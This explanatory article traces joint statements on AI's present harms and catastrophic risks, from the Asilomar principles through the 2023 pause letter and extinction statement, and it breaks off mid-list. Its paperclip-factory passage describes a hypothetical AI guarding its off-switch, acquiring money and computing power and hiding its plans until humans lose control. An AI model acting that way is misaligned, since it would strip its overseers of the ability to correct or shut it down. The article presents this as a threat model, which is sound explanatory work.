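# Joint statements on AI's present harms and catastrophic risks

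## Two communities concerned with AI risk, and what a joint statement tries to do

A joint statement on artificial intelligence (AI) is a short text, signed by parties who disagree on other matters, that addresses both present harms and catastrophic risk. Present harms are those that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, disinformation, loss of privacy and the exploitation of workers or children. Catastrophic risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes mass death or a permanent loss of human control. Governments, scientists and campaigners have issued such statements since 2017, and more often since November 2023, when governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first of a series of AI summits. Addressing both dangers in one text may bring in people who would never sign each other's petitions, but it may also reduce catastrophic risk to a brief mention in a long list.

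### The AI ethics and AI safety communities

The AI ethics community consists of researchers and advocates who work mainly on present harms, fairness, accountability and corporate power. The AI safety community works mainly on extreme risks, especially the risk that people lose control of very capable systems. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026), both took their present shape from the mid-2010s, with ethics gaining momentum as systems in everyday use began to do visible harm, and safety growing out of philosophical arguments about machines more capable than people. Outsiders often miss the difference. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who took leave in 2022 to work on safety at OpenAI, had thought the two names were more or less synonymous until he learned that the communities "despise each other". Häggström (2024) retells the story in *On the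 troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* and considers the line exaggerated but partly true.

Work in AI ethics usually starts from a system already in use. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) lists documented cases, including a health algorithm that referred too few Black patients. The algorithm needed no goals of its own or unusual abilities to cause this harm. Researchers in this tradition look for the cause in the surrounding institution as much as in the code, since a system can reproduce old inequalities on a large scale while working exactly as its owners expect. Their remedies therefore include regulation, legal liability and a say in the design for the people affected.

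Work in AI safety starts from misalignment, which means that an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. The standard example is a paperclip factory. Suppose a company gives a very capable system the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The company means within reason, at a profit and without hurting anybody, but the system's goal includes only the number of paperclips. The system would make no paperclips if it were switched off, so if it can work this out, it has a reason to keep people away from the switch. It also has a reason to acquire money and computing power, since more of both would mean more paperclips. While people are still strong enough to stop it, it does best to hide its plans. The end result is loss of control, in which humans can no longer correct, limit or shut down the system.

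The story doesn't require malice. It illustrates that intelligence helps a system reach its goals without determining what those goals are. Häggström, who places himself mostly on the safety side, breaks the underlying argument into three premises: that people can build machines vastly superior to humans at the skills needed to take over the world, that they can do so in the not too distant future, and that such machines may acquire goals alien to ours unless developers prevent it. He grants that nobody has proved the last premise the way one proves a theorem. The main factual disagreement between the communities is about how likely uncontrollable AI is. According to *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024), safety researchers generally think that continued progress will eventually produce agents nobody can control, while ethics researchers put the chance of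 this in the foreseeable future near zero. Much of the dispute over urgency and money follows from this disagreement, including the ethics side's charge that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from present harms.

The communities also trust different evidence. Safety researchers rely on red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke a model's worst behavior, while ethics researchers rely on audits of systems in their social setting. Silva used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found that 94 percent of the safety papers relied on automated measurements. Bo and colleagues note that few published studies across the two fields collect data directly from people. Interviews and participatory methods are still more established in ethics. Silva also found that 78 percent of ethics papers and 11 percent of safety papers mention direct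 harm to society. This result deserves less weight because Silva, an open critic of AI safety, had told the classifier to count any research on harms to people and groups as ethics, so part of the gap comes from the definition.

Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17. Researchers across disciplines agreed that studies with human participants are valuable, though those with technical backgrounds tended to value them less. Several technical interviewees complained about colleagues who reduce harm to a single score. The team recruited mostly through a conference meant to bring the two communities together, so the wider fields probably disagree more than these results suggest.

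This difference over evidence matters when people draft a joint statement. Someone who has spent years documenting discrimination will ask for a documented case of AI taking control. Safety researchers rely on argument and on tests of what today's models will do under pressure, because a documented case of permanent loss of control would come too late to be useful.

### Where the line blurs

Some problems concern both communities. Disinformation is a present harm, because people already spread deepfakes, and it could become a catastrophic risk if it grows until a society can no longer govern itself. Both communities also worry about opacity, because nobody can fully trace how a large AI model gets from its input to its output. Ethics researchers want explanations that people can act on after an automated system rejects their job or loan application, while safety researchers study the model's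 internal computations to monitor and control its behavior. Weak oversight is another shared concern, but ethics researchers usually ask who is accountable for the damage, and safety researchers often ask how people can supervise a system more capable than they are.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, found these shared topics in a corpus of 3,555 papers. Yet researchers in the two fields seldom write together, as Roytburg and Miller (2025) showed from co-authorship records in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. The overlap can help a drafter attract signatures from both sides, but it can also hide differences in what they mean. One side may take a call for "transparency" to mean a right to an explanation, and the other a laboratory technique.

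The labels "near-term" and "long-term" fit the two communities badly. Bristow and colleagues point out that bias and discrimination will not go away soon, and the control problem may cause serious harm within a decade. Häggström wants to drop the terms because many experts no longer expect the decisive advances to be decades away. He also describes a third camp, the accelerationists, who mainly fear that safety worries and regulation will slow AI down, and he regards the ethics and safety communities as natural allies against them. Bristow and colleagues add open-source developers, regulators, investors and people from the world's poorer majority, many of whom combine views in ways that fit neither stereotype. Signatories of a joint statement can come from any of these groups.

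### Two meanings of "safety"

"Safety", the word that appears most often in these documents, has two senses, which the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) distinguish in *What Is AI Safety?*. Their wide definition, the Safety Conception, counts a research project as AI safety if and only if it is "aimed at preventing or reducing harms from AI systems' development and deployment". This covers work on bias, misinformation and privacy. Their narrow definition, the Catastrophic Conception, limits the field exclusively or primarily to catastrophic harms from future AI systems. They also discuss a view of AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, which matters less for public statements. They observe that many researchers would accept the wide definition if asked, yet speak and act on the narrow one.

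Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue for the wide sense of "AI safety." A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text it learned from, and a definition that separates the two problems hides this shared cause. Some catastrophic scenarios are larger versions of harms that social researchers already study, such as AI undermining democratic processes until people lose political power for good. And if safety means catastrophe, governments that consult "AI safety experts" will leave out the experts on discrimination.

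One objection is that catastrophic risk would then lose priority. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that it would lose only its automatic priority and would have to be compared with other problems on its merits, though they suspect it would not come out ahead. That will not reassure the safety community, because when problems are compared by expected harm, one with victims we can count has an advantage over an event that has never happened, however large the danger really is.

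In practice, companies mostly follow the narrow sense of "safety". Developers of the most capable models publish frameworks that set out which dangerous abilities would trigger which precautions. According to Silva, these frameworks converge on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and most contain no trigger for discrimination. Silva names two exceptions, from the chipmaker NVIDIA and the model developer Cohere. Readers may therefore disagree about whether a pledge to develop AI "safely" covers hiring software at all.

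### Kinds of text, and the questions to ask of them

Drafters have produced three kinds of text, and they do different jobs.

An inventory lists many risks side by side. Governments favor this form, and the best-known example is the declaration they signed at Bletchley Park. Each party finds its own concern on the list, and the parties don't have to agree on how to rank the risks.

A many-reasons text makes one demand and gives several reasons for it. A parent worried about children, a trade unionist worried about jobs and a scientist worried about extinction can agree to ask for the same halt or law without persuading one another about anything else.

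A single-risk text addresses only one danger, as did the short statement on extinction that scientists and company heads signed in May 2023. Such a text is not a joint statement in the sense used above, but it is a useful comparison because it shows how much space and precision catastrophic risk can get when a text covers nothing else.

These texts can contain both recognition clauses, which name a concern without committing or asking anyone to act on it, and action clauses, which commit the signatories to a step or demand one. The open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, published in March 2023 had a clear action clause. It asked every AI laboratory to stop training any system stronger than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months.

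A recognition clause can count for little, as the treatment of a remark by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, shows. He told *Rolling Stone* in 2023 that machines replacing humans as the leading intelligence was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, and added that these "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently". Häggström accuses two critics of AI safety, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, of maliciously cutting off the ending. Silva later quoted the remark and stopped at the same place. The cut is unfair to Hinton, but in the missing words he does not say who should confront these harms, or how.

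Five questions bring out what a given document contains and what it achieved.

1. Do the signatories name present harms? A general reference to "risks" or "ethical concerns" does not count, whereas discrimination, deepfakes or the exploitation of children does.
2. Do they name loss of control, or misalignment as its cause? "Serious harm" is too vague, and the word "safety" on its own answers neither this question nor the one about present harms.
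3. Which of the two concerns gets an action clause? A text can describe both with equal feeling and then ask for a step that bears on only one.
4. Who signed? The useful information is which community, government or company each signer comes from, and whether they had refused earlier texts.
5. What followed? Laws, budgets, new institutions and changed company conduct count, as does a later text that repeats the promise or quietly drops it.

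### Broader agreement and dilution

A joint statement wins broader agreement when some of the people who accept its action clause would have refused the same clause in a document about only one concern. No one can observe that refusal directly, so the best evidence is a signer's own record. Bristow and colleagues call people who openly agree with the other side on some point "surprising validators". A researcher who publicly rejected a petition about extinction and then signs a demand based partly on the risk of extinction is stronger evidence than a hundred signers who would have signed anything on the subject.

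In a weaker condition that looks similar, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call compartmentalized coexistence, groups share a venue and each states its priorities, but nobody raises the hard disagreements. An inventory full of recognition clauses is a written example of this condition. They acknowledge that compartmentalized coexistence can build broad coalitions and present a united front to regulators. It can also leave problems that lie between the two fields unattended, and it lets people invoke the other community's concerns as cover while changing nothing in their own work.

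Dilution is the opposite worry to distraction. A text that covers many concerns may give catastrophic misalignment less space, precision or follow-up than a text devoted to that risk would have. Space is the easiest to measure but the least informative, because one sentence that obliges a company to stop training under stated conditions matters more than several paragraphs of alarm. Precision depends on wording. A regulator can work out what to test for from "humans may be unable to shut such systems down", but not from "AI poses profound challenges". Follow-up takes years to judge, and the comparison is always uncertain, because a text about misalignment alone might have had fewer powerful signers and led to nothing.

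A longer list of signatures is weak evidence that a joint statement has brought the two communities together. The pause letter of March 2023 collected more than 30,000 signatures but lacked broad support, and researchers who work on present harms attacked it for putting speculative risks ahead of damage already under way. A long list may mean only that the declaration was vague enough to commit signers to little, but it is no sign of dilution when the demand is specific. If one text attracts twice as many names as the last, the organizers may have weakened the demand, run a better campaign or changed some minds. Distinguishing these explanations requires checking the wording, who had previously declined to sign, and what the signers did afterwards.

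## 2017 to 2022: the first attempts at common ground

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, which later organized the pause letter, gathered more than a hundred researchers, executives and scholars at the Asilomar conference grounds in California. It wanted to find out whether people who work on AI share a vision for the technology. The participants agreed on 23 short statements. The institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) was one of the earliest texts to address both everyday concerns such as privacy and the possibility of an existential catastrophe.

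### The Asilomar principles

The list has three headings. "Research Issues" contains five principles, on matters such as funding and cooperation between developers. "Ethics and Values" contains thirteen, and "Longer-term Issues" contains five.

These headings don't match the two communities. "Ethics and Values" covers personal privacy, the sharing of economic gains, an arms race in autonomous weapons, and explanations for court decisions involving an AI system. It also covers value alignment, the principle that highly autonomous systems should be designed to pursue goals in line with human values. The list therefore doesn't treat misalignment, the safety community's central problem, as only a distant worry. But it does not mention bias, discrimination or disinformation. It comes closest with a question about how to make legal systems fairer, and with a request that whoever controls highly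 advanced AI respect the civic processes on which society depends.

Nearly all the principles use "should", but three use the stronger "must": the ones on liberty and personal data, catastrophic risks, and systems that rapidly improve or copy themselves. The principle on catastrophic risks calls only for planning and mitigation "commensurate with their expected impact", and the expected impact of a catastrophe is its probability multiplied by the harm it would do. The two communities disagree about that probability, so a signer who puts it near zero can accept the principle and do nothing, while a signer who puts it at ten percent can read it as a call for an enormous effort.

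The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the conference organizers chose the Asilomar principles. They condensed views from earlier reports into a draft, surveyed the attendees before the conference and revised the draft heavily. At Asilomar, small groups discussed it, added principles and sometimes wrote rival versions of the same one. A final survey measured support for every version, and the published list contains 23 principles, each supported by at least 90 percent of participants.

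The 90 percent threshold was less strict than it sounds because it applied to each principle separately. If a tenth of participants had opposed each one, the average participant would have opposed about two of the 23. Long-term questions also had strong advocates at the conference. According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017), all three of the centre's founders gave talks or joined panels. The support of nine in ten participants is weak evidence of what researchers who study discrimination would have accepted.

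People who agreed with a principle could also disagree about why it mattered. One principle was to avoid strong assumptions about upper limits on future AI capabilities. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed the list and agreed that scientists should avoid unjustified assumptions. But he told the Future of Life Institute that the principle seemed to imply an immediate danger from superhuman AI, which distracted people from nearer problems such as job loss. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville supported the principle because he thinks safety researchers should prepare for maximally capable AI, as cryptographers prepare for the worst case.

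The list now has 5,720 signatures. According to the encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI*, 1,797 of them come from AI and robotics researchers, and the best-known signers include Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Anthony Romero, executive director of the American Civil Liberties Union. Romero's signature is the most informative of these because he led a civil-rights organization and had no professional stake in the debate about superintelligence. But he may have signed because of the privacy principles, and signing did not oblige him to act on the others.

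The Asilomar AI Principles did not oblige anyone to act. In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017), the organizers offered them as material for discussion and as "aspirational goals". They set no deadlines and appointed nobody to check what signers did. The California Legislature's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), a resolution introduced by Assembly Member Hoover in June 2023, would express support for the principles as guiding values for AI development and policy. It had gone to a committee by late August. Such a resolution may influence later laws, but it creates no duties for developers.

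### The scholarly case for bridging the divide

The dispute over priorities was already public when the conference met. In 2016 Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, wrote in *The New York Times* that warnings about superintelligence were "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". Her main example was discrimination, which the Asilomar list omits. In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) quoted her article as typical of one side and proposed a way to end the dispute.

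Baum, who works at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, calls the two sides presentists and futurists. Presentists want attention to go to existing and near-term AI, and futurists want it to go to AI that could transform the world. He traces much of the futurist position to the moral principle that all human lives count equally, including future lives, which may vastly outnumber those of people alive today. He finds it ironic that the belief in equality that leads people to oppose racial bias in criminal sentencing also leads some futurists to neglect it, since a biased sentence today may have little effect on the distant future. Because the disagreement is partly moral, a change of vocabulary will not settle it.

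Baum therefore recommends dividing people instead into "societalists", who want AI developed for its effects on society, and "intellectualists", who pursue it for its own sake. Presentists and futurists who care about AI's effects then become allies. He suggests they work together to make it normal for AI researchers to care about consequences. They can also work on technical problems that affect weak and powerful systems alike, such as the unintended harms described in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues. Finally, they can support policies on today's AI, which will give officials the expertise and institutions they need for later systems.

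He advises emphasizing near-term issues as a tactic, because researchers and officials respond to them more readily. He expects some people who join for that reason to become interested in the long term. A campaigner against discrimination could reasonably resent an ally who treats her cause as a way to recruit people to another.

Baum ends by rewriting Crawford's paragraph so that both factions could agree with it. He mentions inequality, then medical products, self-driving cars and weapons, and finally writes that "there may be some chance" of an existential threat. The result is in effect a short joint statement, and it shows how easily such statements can dilute a concern, since even a writer from an institute devoted to global catastrophe put that risk last and hedged it.

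In 2019 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote about the subject in the first issue of *Nature Machine Intelligence*. According to the website of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, where Ó hÉigeartaigh was executive director, they argued that debate about AI often splits into near-term and long-term camps, that this divide is a mistake, and that the connections between the two perspectives deserve more attention. Baum had asked two groups with different interests to form an alliance, while Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh questioned whether those interests were so separate.

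Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, explained why the two labels cause confusion. They found that writers use "near-term" and "long-term" for four different things:

- capabilities, meaning whether the concern is about current AI or much more advanced systems;
- impacts, meaning whether the effects are immediate or reach far into the future;
- certainty, meaning how well people understand the problem;
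- extremity, meaning how large the harm would be.

Each of these is a matter of degree, and an issue can be near-term in one respect and long-term in another. A sentencing algorithm that treats Black defendants more harshly is a current system, and the harm is well documented. But if its decisions deepen inequality in ways that later generations cannot undo, its impact is long-term. Prunkl and Whittlestone worry that researchers neglect issues like this one because the issues belong to neither camp.

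The labels also obscure what people disagree about. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni disputed the warnings of Nick Bostrom, author of the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important and feasible it is to work on the danger now.

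Prunkl and Whittlestone recommend that researchers state which of the four dimensions they mean and explain the beliefs behind their priorities. This would remove some false disagreements. But they accept that working on well-understood problems conflicts to some degree with working on the most extreme ones, and they suspect that this tension drives much of the split. So two people who follow their advice may understand each other and still want to spend the same money on different things.

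### Incompletely theorized agreement

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, looked for a way to cooperate that would work even if the disagreement never went away. They borrowed the idea of an incompletely theorized agreement from the American constitutional law scholar Cass Sunstein. Judges on the same court can agree that the state may not punish a particular speaker without agreeing on why free speech matters, whether because it helps people find the truth, because democracy needs it or because individuals have a right to it. Stix and Maas add the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an example from world politics.

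An agreement of this kind makes sense when a practical problem cannot wait and the underlying disagreement is hard to resolve, either because the evidence will not arrive soon or because people lack the time to argue it through. The parties then stop discussing their principles and look for a specific measure that each side can approve by its own standards. If they find one, they support it together, and neither has to accept the other's reasons or give up its own.

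Stix and Maas wanted common ground on AI because they feared that policymakers would treat a quarreling research community as a set of interest groups. They also thought that the time for shaping policy might be short, since public ideas about a new technology harden. They offer three historical comparisons. In nanotechnology, a public dispute in 2003 between K. Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley reduced the field to a caricature. In genetics, scientists and lawyers met in 1975, also at Asilomar, and set shared standards for research on recombinant DNA. In nuclear policy, a community of technical and social scientists agreed on concrete goals and helped prepare the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The comparisons make the argument plausible, but three selected cases cannot show that unity caused the successes, and the missile treaty also required two governments that wanted it.

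People with very different fears can support the same policy. Stix and Maas give the example of rules against opaque systems that manipulate what people see and believe. Critics of surveillance support such rules because companies and governments already use these systems to influence behavior, while people concerned with the far future worry that one generation might someday use such technology to lock in its values forever. The other areas Stix and Maas propose are norms for publishing AI research that others could misuse, the regulation of military AI, and policies against disinformation.

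Mandatory testing before release shows how the mechanism would work. A law could forbid companies to release an AI system until independent testers have examined it and published their findings. A campaigner against bias would support the law because people who lose a job or a loan to a biased system usually cannot tell what happened, and a test could reveal the problem before it harms anyone. A misalignment researcher would support it because a system might conceal goals its developers never intended, and a company may be unable to recall it once copies have spread. Both would gain a legal right of access to the systems and a profession of independent testers, which they might not win separately, even if the campaigner thinks the researcher's scenario is science fiction and the researcher thinks the campaigner worries about the smaller problem.

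### Where the agreement breaks

The law in this example leaves open several questions that its two supporters would answer differently, which becomes a problem when someone has to write the regulations.

| Question for the regulator | Bias campaigner | Misalignment researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Which systems need a test? | Any system that helps decide about jobs, loans or medical care, however simple | The most capable general-purpose models, whatever their intended use |
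| When should testers examine them? | In the setting where people will use them, and again after release | During training, before the developer relies on them internally |
| What counts as failure? | Worse results for one group of people than for another | Signs of deception or of resistance to shutdown |

A threshold based on computing power would include the largest models but leave out most hiring software, while one based on use would include the hiring software but might miss a powerful model that no company has yet used for anything sensitive. Which threshold each of the two supporters wants depends on the reasons they agreed to set aside.

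Lawmakers can resolve some of these conflicts by bargaining. They can create two categories of systems with separate tests and rule that failing either test blocks a release, so that neither side has to rank the other's concern against its own.

Money is harder to divide. Suppose the regulator can afford one more team. Misalignment testers would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills a billion people by one in a million, which would save 1,000 lives on average. A team auditing medical software would save 50. The researcher accepts these figures and wants the testers. The campaigner thinks the catastrophe is a thousand times less likely, so she estimates that the testers would save one life on average, and she wants the audit. The figures are invented, but real budgets raise the same problem, because no one can calculate the best use of the money without the probability that the parties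 agreed not to discuss. They could split the money equally, but neither has a reason to think an equal split is right, and they would have the same argument over every new budget.

A group can also acknowledge every kind of risk and still object to the order of priorities. AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies the social effects of automated systems, takes long-term risks seriously. But its *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) objects that superintelligence gets "outsized attention" when capable models already in use need urgent governance.

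Stix and Maas anticipated much of this. They concede that such agreements can be brittle, because the parties never establish where their agreement ends and may find out only when a new question arises. They call these agreements a stopgap. If the communities hurry to agree on one policy, they may cut short a conversation that would have led both to prefer a better policy. They also admit that their proposal assumes AI policy is urgent and the debate is intractable, and that others may dispute both assumptions.

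Stix and Maas's most serious warning is about vagueness. The parties to a careless agreement may settle on a phrase such as "responsible AI development" when they should have named a certification scheme with particular tests. They would then have stopped debating their principles without getting a usable policy, which Stix and Maas call a "worst-of-both-worlds scenario". The Asilomar principle on expected impact comes close to this. Nearly everybody at the conference supported it, but it doesn't specify how much a company should spend on preventing a catastrophe. Governments faced the same temptation to be vague when they negotiated the Bletchley Declaration in 2023.

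### Shared opponents and a wider coalition

Stix and Maas wanted cooperation on selected policies and did not expect the communities to merge. After the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, an essay on an internet forum popular with the safety community argued that people who disagree about what AI will do could still belong to one political movement. It blamed both kinds of harm on a handful of companies that make decisions for everyone without oversight. If today's AI is much less impressive than these companies claim, the essay reasoned, they are using hype to excuse the damage it does, and if superhuman AI is close, they are risking everyone's lives. In either case, it proposed restricting them through competition law, legal liability and limits on AI research.

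This argument is easier to explain to the public than an incompletely theorized agreement, and it gives a coalition a reason to stay together beyond a single bill. It also partly addresses the budget problem. Halting the development of larger models costs the regulator relatively little and would address both concerns, so supporters don't have to decide which one matters more.

Some readers of the essay objected that people who agree on the need for tests will still disagree strongly about which tests to run. The essay's defenders replied that each group could run its own, while the coalition concentrated on public campaigning and regulation. Readers also objected that members might stop saying things their allies find strange, which would make everyone's reasoning worse. This would probably affect the safety community more, since its central claim is the one that outsiders find strange.

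Another objection was that the size of the danger matters. If AI poses no risk of extinction, its benefits might outweigh its harms, just as wind farms can be worth building although they kill some birds. The reply was that the essay addressed people who already consider the current risks unacceptable. With that limit, the proposal can unite critics of AI companies, but it gives undecided people no reason to join them.

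The idea of a common source also fits some harms better than others. The companies that build the largest models are plausible targets for anyone worried about loss of control, disinformation or concentrated power. But many discriminatory systems are fairly simple programs that hospitals, employers and public agencies buy from ordinary vendors. A halt to frontier research would not fix the health algorithm that referred too few Black patients. A campaigner who joined the coalition to help those patients would need the statement to include a second demand, and organizers would have to decide how much room to give it, as they did when drafting the later Pro-Human AI Declaration.

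## Spring and summer 2023: the open letters on pausing AI and on extinction

The movement that the essay proposed would have needed a founding text, and researchers and campaigners published three candidates between March and June 2023: the pause letter, a single sentence about human extinction, and a statement from the main conference on AI ethics. None of them united the two communities, although the wording of the pause letter came closer than its reputation suggests.

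### The text of the pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated March 22, runs two pages before the signatures and presents its concerns as four questions. Two are about everyday life: whether to let machines spread propaganda, and whether to automate every job, including the fulfilling ones. The other two are whether to develop nonhuman minds that might one day outnumber and replace us, and whether to risk losing control of civilization. The letter does not use the word "extinction," but it does combine catastrophic risks with a present harm, since anyone with a chatbot could already produce propaganda cheaply.

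The drafters proposed an equally mixed set of policies: new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks to distinguish synthetic material from real, independent audits, liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for technical safety research. Watermarks could help a campaigner against deepfakes, and liability rules could help a person whom an algorithm had wrongly refused a loan.

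The pause itself would have done much less about propaganda or job losses. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), it would not have applied to systems already on the market. Throughout the six months, propagandists could have used GPT-4 and employers could have kept replacing staff with it. Half of the questions that justified the pause were about present harms, but the letter put the remedies for those harms further down, among measures for developers and policymakers to pursue "in parallel".

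The drafters also left out the harms that ethics researchers had documented most thoroughly. They did not mention discrimination, privacy, or the workers companies pay to filter disturbing output.

### Why people read it as a letter about the far future

The drafters warned of "powerful digital minds" that nobody could understand or reliably control. They also cited the paper *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* as evidence that current systems were starting to compete with humans at general tasks. A researcher who thought GPT-4 much less impressive than that might have shared their worry about propaganda but could not sign only that part.

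The letter's backers also affected its reception. Fortune (2023) opened its coverage with Elon Musk and the Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak, and Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* noted that Musk's foundation was a major donor to the institute. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that Musk had no role in drafting the letter. The institute's staff wrote it after consulting AI experts, including the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of several nonprofits. Everyone else first saw it when asked to sign, so an ethics researcher who disliked the phrase about digital minds could decline to sign but could not suggest different wording.

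The pause letter cited ethics researchers. Its first footnote lists twelve works, beginning with *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues about the risks of ever larger language models. Within days, four of the researchers cited there had objected to the letter. Margaret Mitchell, a coauthor of the paper who had once overseen ethical AI research at Google, told Reuters that it was unclear what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant, and that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

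Another of the four, Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, had coauthored a paper arguing that present-day AI could worsen climate change and the danger of nuclear war by influencing people's decisions. Her work made the connection between deployed systems and catastrophic outcomes that a joint statement needs. She objected because, as she put it, AI does not need human-level intelligence to make those risks worse. Tegmark answered that citing people implies only that they support the sentence in question. That is the normal rule in scholarship, but a citation in a petition also looks like an endorsement of the petition, which these researchers had not agreed to give.

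Fourteen months later, Axios' *Open letters can't slow AI's juggernaut* (2024) described the letter as a warning about risks to human survival. Axios reported that the letter received wide news coverage but no pause followed, and that every major technology company eventually joined the AI race.

### The reply from the "Stochastic Parrots" authors

On March 31, DAIR (2023), the Distributed AI Research Institute that Gebru founded, published a reply by the paper's listed authors. They supported the call for watermarks, which they had also made in 2021, and agreed that unelected technology leaders should not make such decisions. They added that academics who depend on Silicon Valley's money should not make them either.

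They objected mainly to the letter's picture of AI. They argued that writing about digital minds leads users to believe that something sentient produces the text. Users then trust chatbots too much, and responsibility shifts from the company to its product. They blamed this picture on longtermism, the view that people in the far future matter as much as people alive today, which they called a dangerous ideology. They said the institute had neglected the exploitation of workers and theft of data, synthetic media that reproduce oppression, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They were also offended that a footnote listed eugenics as having "potentially catastrophic" effects, since eugenics has done real harm since the nineteenth century.

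They claimed that the institute had addressed none of the ongoing harms, which is too strong. Their own list of harms included synthetic media, and the institute had asked about machine-made propaganda and proposed the watermarks they had just praised. They were right that it had not addressed the harms involving workers and data.

They instead demanded rules that would immediately require companies to tell people when they are looking at synthetic media, document and disclose their training data and model architectures, and take responsibility for what their products produce. They also wanted people already affected by AI, including migrants, artists and gig workers, to have a say.

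They did not defend training larger models. They wrote that the profit motive drives the race and that the race is not inevitable, so they might have supported a halt for their own reasons. But the kind of agreement Stix and Maas proposed works only if signatories don't have to endorse one side's reasons, and the pause letter required them to.

In its FAQ, published the same day, the institute listed discrimination, misinformation, environmental damage and the concentration of economic power among the harms that AI systems of any capacity cause. It pointed to its support for the European Union's AI Act and said that these harms and the risks of powerful AI were not mutually exclusive concerns. That passage would have answered much of the criticism if it had been in the letter, but the FAQ carried a disclaimer that it did not necessarily reflect the signatories' views.

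### One sentence about extinction

On May 30, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a signed statement of only 22 words. The *Statement on AI Risk* reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

According to *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023), Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said the statement was brief in order to unite experts who disagreed about particular risks and remedies but shared a general concern. A menu of 30 interventions, he said, "dilutes the message".

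The tactic worked on people with very different expectations. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI, said in Fast Company Middle East's *What is the real point of all these letters warning about AI?* that the sentence sounds true both to people who think the problem is largely under control and to people who expect advanced AI to kill everyone by default. He called it "a tent large enough to include me". But the signers agreed on a reason without proposing any measures, the reverse of what Stix and Maas had recommended, so a government that accepted the sentence would not know what to do next.

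The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the extinction statement, whereas few people from the leading laboratories had signed the pause letter. The most likely explanation is that a pause would have meant these companies losing half a year of work on their most important product, while agreeing that reducing the risk of extinction is a priority did not require them to do anything.

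The organizers acknowledged other harms in the material accompanying the one-sentence statement, but not in the statement itself. A short introduction mentions a broad spectrum of urgent risks without naming any. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) calls it crucial to address the damage that AI is already doing. Hendrycks named systemic bias, misinformation and cyberattacks among the urgent risks. He said societies can manage several risks at once, so "it's not 'either/or' but 'yes/and.'" His remarks would have made a reasonable clause recognizing other harms, but they were not in the text the company heads signed.

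### Bender and Whittaker on the extinction statement

Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, said in Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses ‘Risk of Extinction’* that the statement looked like a media stunt. She said it made the companies' technology seem far more powerful than it is and drew attention away from what they were already doing. Her examples included polluted information, bias at scale, exploitative work, border surveillance and the theft of creative work.

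Meredith Whittaker, an AI researcher who had left Google under pressure in 2019 and now led the Signal Foundation, criticized the executives. "We'll know it isn't just theater when they quit their jobs," she told Fast Company Middle East, and when they unplug the data centers. She said they were among the few people with the power to stop the work, yet they were calling on somebody else to act, as if an American president had publicly begged for an executive order. Goudarzi (2023) similarly asked in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* why people keep releasing and improving a technology that frightens them so much.

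This criticism applies more to the executives than to the other signers, since a professor cannot shut down a data center. Geoffrey Hinton, the first name on the list, had quit his job at Google that month to speak more freely about the dangers.

Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, called the comparison with pandemics misleading because pandemics already affect millions of people, while the idea of AI destroying humanity is hypothetical. But the statement also mentions nuclear war, and governments spend a great deal to prevent a nuclear war that has never happened. Deborah Raji, a computer scientist and fellow at Mozilla, raised a harder question to answer when she asked why something should have to threaten extinction to matter.

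The critics could also point to the conduct of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. In May he told the Senate that AI was dangerous enough to need government intervention. The same month, he warned that his company might leave the European Union over the AI Act, which would have required summaries of the copyrighted material used in training. Fast Company Middle East inferred that he may prefer rules about distant dangers, which lawmakers are unlikely to pass soon, to rules about today's products.

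### The distraction argument, step by step

Taken together, these criticisms make an argument with four premises.

1. Public attention, research money and lawmakers' time are scarce.
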